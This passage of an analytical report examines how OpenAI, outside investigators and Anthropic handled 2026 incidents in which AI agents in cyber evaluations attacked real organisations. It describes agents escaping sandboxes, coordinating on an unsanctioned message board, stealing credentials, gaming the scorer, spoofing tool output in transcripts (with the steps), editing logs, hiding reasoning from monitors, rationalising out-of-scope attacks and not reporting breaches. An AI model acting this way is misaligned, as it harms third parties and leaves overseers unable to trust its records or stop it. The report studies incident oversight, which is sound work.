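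If this account is right, it supports the premise that people responsible for a test want it to finish. But the pressure may not have applied to the July runs in the same way, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. Employees told the newspaper that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. It is not publicly known whether either of them heard about the 27 June alert.

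### The new rules for stopping a test

As a remedy, OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and all evaluations in which the model uses tools. For models in the class of Astra, its next flagship, it also requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. The monitors check the model's reasoning and actions for behavior such as deception, attempts to bypass security and removal of data.

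When a monitor flags something serious, the procedure works like this:

1. The system notifies security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes from the time the activity surfaces.
2. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Whoever receives the page may end the experiment.
3. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

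The third step reverses the decision of 27 June, when the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. An on-call engineer no longer has to persuade anyone that something is wrong, which is probably the most valuable change in the plan.

The responders of 27 June had traced their alert to ExploitGym, so they could have closed it as false well within half an hour if "false" meant that the activity came from the company's own test and not an intruder. If it meant that the agent had stayed within scope, they would have had to pause the run. OpenAI is drafting a list of behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to cross a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs. What the responders found in June would have required escalation under such a list. IANS recommends similar thresholds tied to fixed actions, with an investigation before anyone restores access.

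False alarms are another problem with the rule, and OpenAI hasn't published how often its monitors raise them on cyber tests. If there are several a night, staff will be under pressure to label doubtful alerts as false. The research team helps assess the alert, and some of its members may have designed the test. They can supply context that security staff lack, but they could also talk the security staff out of a pause. OpenAI doesn't say what happens when the teams disagree.

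Even if everyone meets the targets, an hour can pass between the first sign and the pause. On 11 July, 26 minutes after the agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server, working credentials were on the message board for other agents to use. OpenAI seems to recognise the problem and is building tools that halt evaluations across the company by task, agent or type of job. It is also working on automatically ending an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

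The company has also promised to make decision rights clearer by settling in advance who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify an affected outsider and approve a restart. Restarts need their own rule because one that covered only stopping would not have applied to the restart on 7 July. OpenAI hasn't published the names or positions of the people who will hold these powers, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the team that designed a test may also approve its restart.

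Management can stop work on a much larger scale. In August, after a public breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It did so at considerable cost and moved staff to security and safety work. Nothing in its account suggests that an observer below management could have ordered such a pause.

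### Would the present monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running at the time. This is plausible, because the agents went back online just after midnight on 8 July and first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, so a monitor would have had more than three days to detect them. The models also wrote openly about what they were doing. One agent continued its attack after noting that it was targeting a third party with a leaked token, "potentially outside intended scope".

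No outsider has published a check of the claim. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but doesn't say that the monitor was among them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but that inquiry examined the agents' conduct and was not a test of the monitor.

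During its investigation, OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' ability to find the kinds of behaviour involved. OpenAI doesn't say whether the deployed system includes those improvements. If it includes them, its success on the July transcripts comes partly from its developers' knowledge of the incident. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's developers had never seen, and would report false alarms as well as correct detections.

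The next models may also be harder to monitor. A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) notes that when GPT-6 Astra launched in September, OpenAI described it as "less monitorable" and reported signs that the model hid its thinking when it knew it was being watched. A monitor that works well on agents that state their plans could do much worse on such a model. OpenAI's monitors also cover actions, which helps, and the company plans to use separate sensors on machines and networks.

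A day's warning would have been less than OpenAI already had. The internal team saw the agents more than six weeks before the breach, and the on-call staff investigated them two weeks before it. The new monitoring adds an alert for the days when nobody was looking, but its value depends on someone pausing the run when paged.

### The advisory group and the board committee

Two internal bodies are senior to the people who run and watch tests. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from different parts of the company, assesses what frontier models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees the company's safety and security practices.

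The advisory group does only moderately well on the four kinds of independence. Its members probably don't design individual tests, but OpenAI's report doesn't name the members or rule out that they do. They work for the company and advise its leaders, who can decline the advice. The group counts as a non-participating internal group only if its members took no part in the test under review.

The committee is further from the design team and sits above management, which is why OpenAI describes its oversight as independent, but it is less well placed to get information. In its first public account of the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was regularly briefing the committee on its new controls. A committee that depends on briefings learns only what the company's staff know and choose to pass on, and in early July even the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood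 the significance of the message board.

Both bodies review policies and decisions, which takes days or weeks, so neither could have watched the runs as they happened. But they could have set the stopping rule beforehand or demanded a review before the restart. OpenAI doesn't say whether either knew about the May observation or the June alert before the breach.

### Who decided what became public

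The first public account credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the anomalous activity. This was accurate for 19 July, but the account did not mention the warnings from May and June, which OpenAI described five weeks later. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary says they "should have".

Casar's office says OpenAI has not answered its questions about how often the company's models had gained unauthorised internet access, or about reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. In a separate case, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed an agent swarm's takeover of a German wiki site only after Reuters had written about it, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. European law may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says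 earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that the duty to report serious incidents begins when a company puts a model on the market, and the prototype behind most of the attack never reached the market.

Internal observers also have to consider their own jobs. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI says that all three broke its rules on sensitive information. The former employees call this a pretext. In a post quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

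OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Even if that is true, the firings may discourage colleagues as much as if it were false, because they also have to decide whether to speak up without knowing why the three were fired. The three wrote that current employees were afraid to speak up, and addressed their letter to the advisory group and the board committee, among others.

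Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigators. He says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with them. The letter warns that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors less access. OpenAI replied that it remained committed to outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

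## METR and Redwood's investigation inside OpenAI: what outsiders could see and say

METR is a non-profit that assesses whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes. The dismissed employees feared that OpenAI might stop working with it. In late July and August 2026, two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working for METR under contract. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Their job was to read the records after the tests and report what the agents had done. They had not watched the tests and could not have stopped them.

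### The terms

On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. Greenblatt and his colleagues explain that METR had already proposed close equivalents of the first six for any such inquiry, and that OpenAI asked for the seventh.

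OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It chose 26 June because agents first gained administrator rights in Artifactory that day, and 13 July because it was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. This excluded the message boards in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. Even within this period, virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, and the investigators saw only one from before OpenAI replaced Artifactory on 6 July.

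Several subjects were off limits: how well the safeguards worked, how far the security compromise went, how OpenAI had investigated it, and whether its remedies would help. The investigators also didn't examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They therefore investigated the agents but hardly examined the company. No outsider examined why on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June or who approved the restart on 7 July.

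METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, which the investigators used to analyse the evidence. Few non-profits could pay that much for every incident, so the company under investigation in effect decided how thorough the analysis could be. In this case OpenAI was generous, and it raised the investigators' rate limit tenfold between the first and third visits.

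The investigators could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They also couldn't run the research prototype, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Nobody could therefore test how the prototype would behave in a similar situation.

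### How much of the evidence they had

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and each time they learned enough to rewrite much of their report.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Could the investigators find who wrote a message? |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Not yet tested |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | For 3 of 15 messages about the attack |
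| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | For 99 of 100 messages of all kinds |

The last column shows the results of a test of whether the transcripts were complete. The investigators had a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. They drew messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. With a complete set of transcripts, they should have found nearly every author.

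On the second visit, the investigators could identify very few of the agents that had written messages on the message board. OpenAI repeated the search more carefully and found six of the fifteen authors, then tried about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. It had selected the transcripts for this visit by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion, so the investigators had been reading about the parts that OpenAI already knew to look for. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that matched a plain text search for the message board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that posted them and linked six more to an agent.

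Other outside investigators should copy this test, because it lets them measure how much they haven't received. The test depends on the list of messages being complete. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through Artifactory, but the investigators did not check that estimate carefully. Agents also had administrator rights over the system that stored the board by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Greenblatt and his colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any way that mattered, but can't rule it out.

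The extra data changed the findings as well as the confidence in them. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, the public might never have heard about this from them. OpenAI deserves credit for the invitations. But the investigators had asked for broader data on 3 August, and the company went ahead without it because collecting it would take too long. It reversed that decision only after the test had shown how much was missing.

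### What the agents did with their own doubts

About 1,200 agents used the board in the period under investigation, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Those who joined generally understood that the attack was out of scope. One reasoned that attacking outside infrastructure was not intended, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Many agents recognised the breach, but they were no use as observers. The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that considered telling a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. One decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Others took their concerns to the message board, which they treated as an authority. One agent refused to take part in the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset, but neither told OpenAI.

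OpenAI's account left out the prompt it had given the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, but the outside investigators, Greenblatt and his colleagues, describe its substance. The prompt told each agent to use only the specified software flaw and said that the agent would fail if it used any other approach. This makes it much harder to argue that the agents misunderstood the task.

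### Answers or the scorer

OpenAI and the investigators explain the attack on Hugging Face differently. OpenAI writes that agents inferred that the site might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks, and attacked it to solve those tasks. The investigators think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The investigators' best evidence is the order of events. Within an hour of the board's creation, one agent suggested that anyone could calculate the flags from a published formula and its default setting. Another agent later extracted a real flag and confirmed it matched. METR and Redwood told Forlini that this happened within hours of the agents finding each other, and that the agents then spent nearly all their effort making the flag look legitimate. They no longer needed anyone's answers by 11 July, when hundreds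 of agents turned to Hugging Face.

The agents' stated reasons are less clear. The investigators had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or the records of earlier runs. When it had to name one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. These categories overlap, because the record of an earlier run might contain an answer and also show how the scorer had treated it. The investigators had no time to check the labels in detail.

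The two explanations differ mostly in emphasis, and they may fit different days. On 8 July, agents were asking each other for evaluation material hosted on Hugging Face, which fits OpenAI's account. The investigators' explanation better fits the mass attack three days later.

The reason agents break out matters for oversight. If they do it to get answers, testers can remove the impossible tasks and secure the answers. Agents trying to deceive whatever checks their work have a reason to tamper with the record of their actions, and outside observers rely on that same record.

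### False output in the transcripts

Some agents did learn to falsify that record, by a technique that the investigators call tool-call spoofing. In its most developed form it worked like this:

1. The agent breaks out of its container into the virtual machine around it.
2. There it takes over the process that carries out its commands.
3. It issues a harmless command, and the process runs a different one instead.
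4. The transcript shows the harmless command, followed by whatever output the agent has arranged.

A careful reader can still see the preparations in the transcript and tell that something is wrong, but cannot trust that later commands did what they appear to have done.

The investigators found spoofed output in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. Every case they found was a small, obvious test. In one, a command that should have printed the word REAL and then paused returned SPOOFTEST immediately. The agents were testing the technique in order to stage a capture of the flag that looked legitimate, but the investigators saw none of them do so. They concede they could have missed subtler cases, since good spoofing is hard to detect.

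OpenAI has said that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is consistent with the investigators' findings if OpenAI meant changes to stored logs. The investigators found that agents fed false output to a system that then recorded it accurately, but not that they changed the stored transcripts afterwards. Agents did edit log files within their reach, but the transcripts came from another source, and Greenblatt reports no successful edit of that source up to 13 July.

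OpenAI's statement could also be true for a less reassuring reason. In July, neither a grader nor a chain-of-thought monitor was reading these transcripts, so false output could not have misled either one.

The claims conflict only if OpenAI's graders and monitors would have received true output where the investigators' transcripts contained false output, which seems doubtful. The investigators guess that a grader checking for the intended flaw would have read transcripts like theirs, but OpenAI never ran such a grader. Without confirmation that the logs are the same, it would be wrong to say that either side has refuted the other.

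Agents gained much deeper access to OpenAI's infrastructure between 13 and 19 July, which would have made it easier to rewrite stored transcripts. The investigators say they can't rule out successful edits in that period, which lay outside the window OpenAI had set.

### An OpenAI model reads the evidence

There was too much material for the three investigators to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, the whole set would contain roughly a billion words and take one person more than thirty years to read full-time. The investigators therefore gave most of the work to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed other agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only samples of it.

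The errors they caught were serious. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The first search for deception missed the spoofing, which they found only after a follow-up and a new search aimed at tampering. Even that search missed some cases, including spoofing by the agent that had started the message board.

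Any AI analyst can be careless, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on it. The investigators found that it would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacking agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking label, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

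Greenblatt and his colleagues saw no specific instance of the model lying to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. They also worry that reading so many transcripts about cooperation between agents could have made the model more inclined to side with those agents.

All this weakens the main reason for bringing in outsiders, that their mistakes should differ from the company's. If OpenAI's staff and the outside investigators both rely on the same model to decide which passages a human should read, they will tend to miss the same things, though nobody has measured how often that happened here.

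A model from another developer would help if it didn't share the same blind spots. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI would have allowed one, and sending its transcripts to a competitor's servers would have exposed trade secrets. The investigators could have avoided that problem by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on OpenAI's own machines. It would probably have analyzed the transcripts less well, but having it reread even a few hundred would have shown how often the two models disagreed. The investigators could also have planted some known violations and counted how many their analysts found.

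METR and Redwood defend their use of AI by arguing, fairly, that investigating this incident in the time they had would have been infeasible without it. The realistic alternative was for people to read a much smaller sample properly, and that sample might well have contained none of the important agents.

### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could give a general description of the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact anything else that wasn't already public.

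OpenAI used this right mainly to protect intellectual property. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. The company also removed details about the agents' budgets, how often their containers reset, and how it had trained and used the research prototype.

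OpenAI commented on drafts of the investigators' report four times between 2 and 24 August. Its comments were not limited to confidential information, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. OpenAI drew on their work in writing its own report, but they did not see that report before publication and so could not comment on it. OpenAI could therefore prepare its account of the incident knowing what the investigators would say.

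The investigators put a redaction summary statement on the first page to show readers how these rights had affected the report. They write that, except where the text notes a removal, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The text describes removals where the investigators and OpenAI could agree on a description, and the statement covers the rest. If OpenAI had deleted something important and refused to let the investigators mention it, they could not honestly have signed the statement, and readers would have known that something was missing.

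This is a clever device, and other evaluators could adopt it at no cost. It works only if the company has no power to edit the statement itself, and it leaves a good deal uncovered:

- A removal that the text does mention may still be important. The prototype's training is the obvious example, since it might help to explain the behaviour.
- The test is importance to "our conclusions", and those answer seven agreed questions. Information about the decision of 27 June would not count.
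- The statement concerns information that OpenAI took out of the report, not information that it never supplied.
- It doesn't cover changes of emphasis or tone.

### The price of being invited back

The investigators are unusually open about their own incentives. They write that METR's work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that they didn't want to discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they still stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

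METR has this conflict of interest with more than one company. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has run pilot projects with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it could lose access to several of them if it became known for harsh reports.

The admission helps readers decide what to trust. Diplomacy is less likely to affect a count of spoofed transcripts than the choice of an adjective or of what goes on the first page. The investigators also pressed OpenAI for the missing data, which mattered most to them, and got it. But readers can't tell which judgement calls the concern affected, or in which direction. A third party could check if it had access to a confidential record of every disputed edit.

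The investigation had mixed results on the four kinds of independence. The investigators had no part in designing the tests and answered to no manager at OpenAI. They took no fee, but used the company's models to do the work. They were least independent in their access to information, because OpenAI decided what they could see, and they could not publish without its review.

### The comparison with air accidents

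Critics objected to almost all of these terms. They said the team was too small and the scope too narrow, and asked why nobody from outside had investigated the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems. Some argued that a company that can redact a report and withhold the next invitation has editorial control over the report, and that no other industry would call such a report independent. In their view, OpenAI got the good publicity of an outside investigation without submitting to one. Critics directed most of their anger at the company, and even severe critics praised what the investigators had managed to find.

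Critics wanted an investigation closer to those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States. The board can subpoena documents and testimony, decides which causes to pursue and can publish without an airline's permission. Airlines and manufacturers take part in its investigations because they know the aircraft best, but they don't write its conclusions. Since AI companies are unlikely to volunteer for this kind of investigation, some critics proposed a law requiring it for incidents above a certain severity.

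Before any of this criticism, Greenblatt and his colleagues had argued that bringing in independent researchers early is very valuable. OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way when they arrived, staff made time for them during an unusually busy period, and the company gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Greenblatt and his colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent. They also published four weeks after agreeing the terms, whereas a full air-accident investigation often takes a year or more. A report on these models that took a year would mostly describe systems that companies no longer used.

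Both sides have a point, and the choice depends partly on timing. A quick inquiry at the company's invitation can establish basic facts while they are still useful, and a body with legal powers can follow later and ask about the company's decisions. The precedent is dangerous because the next developer may offer the same terms and treat them as the standard.

Legal powers would also ease the conflict that METR describes. Investigators who don't need a company's invitation have less reason to soften their findings for fear of not being invited back. Companies might respond by recording fewer incidents, so a law would need to require them to keep records and report incidents. A subpoena also wouldn't give investigators the expertise they lack. The investigators needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how the data had been put together, and a government agency would need the same help.

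### METR's proposal for finding root causes

Shortly before the first visit, METR had said that companies should systematically log every incident in which an AI agent acts against its developer's or user's intentions, and investigate the worst in depth. Ideally, it said, independent researchers would lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly. METR had documented 44 such incidents in a May 2026 risk report, drawing on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

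According to The Decoder's description of the proposal, investigators would first establish which models were involved in the misbehaviour, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived people or would have gone further under other conditions. They would then look for the cause, such as a stage of training that rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned remedy would address it. The most thorough version would include ablation tests, in which researchers leave out part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes.

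The six days at OpenAI provided only some of the access that this would take.

| Access that METR wants | What its investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research prototype |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | Nearly complete transcripts for 7–13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar incidents | None, as the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
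| Ablation tests | None, for the same reason |

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could first give the public the basic facts. The work at OpenAI fits the description of the narrower investigation. OpenAI has not announced an outside investigation into why training produced agents that behaved this way, and its decision to lock away the prototype would make one harder.

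Even with access to every item in the table, investigators might not be free to publish what they found. They could trace the behaviour to a stage of training that the company regards as a trade secret. In August, OpenAI removed details of how it had trained the prototype because it considered them trade secrets. An agreement on root causes would therefore need to settle in advance who decides such disputes, because other developers can't use a finding that only the company may read.

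## Anthropic's tests at an outside partner: a false assumption that nobody checked

Prompted by OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its Claude models had also attacked real organisations during cyber tests. The models hadn't needed to break out of a sandbox, because the connection to the internet was open.

Irregular, an Israeli security company that tests models for several AI developers, had built the tests. Anthropic told each model in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the false statement about internet access to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed that the models could reach the internet until late July 2026.

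### A test builder is not an observer

Irregular designed the scenarios, set up the simulated networks and named the fictional companies in them. Anthropic wrote the prompts and connected its models through its own software. It had switched off the filters and monitoring that protect its released products, though the models kept their safety training. Irregular says the instructions in one scenario gave the target's internal addresses, but nothing in the prompts restricted the models to them.

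Anthropic values outside partners partly because they provide "independent, third-party assessments of our models". Irregular doesn't answer to Anthropic's managers, and it can tell them that a model is dangerous. However, it was less independent in judging whether a run stayed within scope, because it had built the network and had good reason to trust it. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a job usually involves thousands of simulations with a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. The company calls the AI developers its customers, so it also had a commercial reason to want the runs to finish.

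Dividing the work between two companies created another gap, because Anthropic could assume that Irregular had sealed the network it built, and Irregular could assume that Anthropic knew how the network was set up. Neither company has published the correspondence that would show what each believed. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, though it argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic. Trying to load a public web page from every machine in the network would have exposed the misunderstanding before the first run.

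Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those at third parties. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and Anthropic's first search found six affected runs. Anthropic hasn't published the size of its samples, but a random sample of 10% of the transcripts would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 1% sample a 6% chance. Even if the sample had included one, a reviewer would still have had to recognise the breach.

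A live observer would have had plenty of time, since each affected run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5, for example, reached the internet at its 30th action and published malicious software at around its 1,400th.

### Four incidents, found one to seven months late

| Model | When it happened (2026) | When Anthropic found it | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Took administrator control of a third party's machine and read one person's personal information |
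| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | April or later | 24 July | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and copied user data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April or later | 24 July | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | June | 24 July | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before stopping |

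Anthropic's July report gives a date for only the earliest of its three incidents, which it places in April. The June date comes from a letter by US Representative Casar (2026), who also questioned OpenAI.

In the January run, the model accidentally gave its target an address that conflicted with another machine's, so it could no longer reach the target. It recognised this and tried to end the task with a command, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its own software. The model tried to give up seven more times. Its first attempt came before it had touched anyone else's machine, so an alert for failed stop commands would have given staff a reason to look at the run in time.

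A working way to end the task might also have prevented the June incident. In that run, the test environment shut down the target after 24 hours, as its settings required, while the model was still working. Anthropic later replayed the run with instructions that let the model end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model ended the task within four turns of finding the target gone.

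Anthropic searched for incidents three times:

| Search | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 23–24 July | 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet | Three incidents |
| August | A set of transcripts that the first search had missed | The January incident |
| August to early September | About 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking | The same four incidents, and none of similar or worse severity |

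The first search began two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests the same day and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The search started because a competitor had published its own failure, although Anthropic calls the review proactive and no victim had complained. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reports, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer.

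The first search relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they missed some. Anthropic discovered this while assembling material to share with METR. METR hadn't yet investigated anything, so in this case preparing for an outside reader was enough to improve the company's own review. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise dates the discovery of the January incident to August.

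For the largest search, an automated scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring but is weaker evidence than the number of transcripts suggests. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. Its designers also knew what those four incidents looked like, and Claude may share blind spots with the Claude models whose work it was reviewing.

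### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A model is aligned if it behaves as its developers intend, and the harness is the software that connects it to the test. Anthropic reasoned that its models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones because they had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access. It was also encouraged that the research model, its most recent, had stopped on its own after recognising a real company.

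By 31 August, the company had added two alignment problems to its explanation. On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew much of its July reasoning in a detailed assessment. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. The company still considers the misconfiguration the immediate cause, and says that these problems are more severe forms of behaviour it had seen before.

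The July investigators read the models' reasoning and accepted the models' description of their own situation, much as the AI analysts in METR's investigation at OpenAI sometimes did. Their verdict was also convenient for Anthropic, since a fault in the setting is less embarrassing than one in the product. But haste would explain the mistake just as well, and Anthropic corrected it within six weeks, before any outside review appeared.

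The September assessment also discloses an unflattering training decision. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with early practice tasks meant to teach the model appropriate boundaries. It chose the version without those tasks, partly because employees found it much more usable, and now calls their removal a mistake. An organisation can evidently report findings against its own interest, at least when the incidents are already public and outsiders are about to investigate.

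### Testing the model's own explanation

Anthropic studied the Mythos 5 run most closely. The model tried to publish its package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Registration required an email address, so the model looked for a phone number to set one up and tried to get money to pay for the number, before finding a free email provider. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet was probably simulated and continued.

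To see how much the context had influenced this conclusion, the researchers showed fresh instances of Mythos 5 the outputs from the run one at a time, without the earlier context. The fresh instances judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

The gap resembles the effect that a misleading story had on fingerprint examiners, but part of it may be justified. The original model's prompt ruled out internet access, and test builders try to make their networks look real, so realistic output was weak evidence of real internet access. The fresh instances lacked that context. But weak evidence adds up, so an observer who is 99.9% sure of a simulation should be only about 50% sure after ten independent signs that are each just twice as likely on the real internet.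 This somewhat overstates the case, because one very detailed replica would explain all the signs at once.

Resampling provides a more direct test. The researchers restarted the model many times from the same point in the transcript, edited what it had just seen, and recorded what it did next. When they strengthened the evidence of a real system shortly before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, with or without that evidence, so what it wrote about its surroundings had little influence on what it did.

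Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

Reminding the model of the scope worked only briefly. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. A test that lasts a thousand turns needs something outside the model to enforce the scope, because an instruction given at the start can become much less effective.

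The other models reacted differently. Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as a real company, so more evidence of this didn't change its behavior. A notice that access was not permitted, however, cut the share of replays in which it acted against the company from about 69% to 23%. The research model, whose decision to stop had encouraged Anthropic in July, stopped in 5.5% of replays from the same point. It would probably have stopped eventually if each such stretch gave it a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping, but it could have gone on indefinitely if its decisions were closely linked. Anthropic doesn't know which was the case.

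These replays are artificial. The transcripts already contained many of the model's earlier steps, which may have pushed it to continue, and in the longer replays another Claude model invented the computers' responses. AI graders classified the results, and the researchers couldn't check every verdict. They are more confident in the differences between conditions than in the absolute rates.

Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into plain-language descriptions. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of them the tool's output indicated that the environment was real. This is consistent with the model having doubts that it didn't write down. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive on its own.

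Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers when questioned. It admitted possible harm in 13% of cases when asked normally and in 27% when the question came as a private note that operators would not read. When it admitted a risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

Anthropic still trusts the written reasoning and these answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That ranking is debatable after July. The resampling results seem more useful to an observer who needs to know whether a model will stop, since they measure its behaviour and do not depend on its honesty.

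### How the model's reasoning misled a monitor

Anthropic then checked whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.8, reads transcripts after the fact and looks mainly for sabotage and unusual recklessness.

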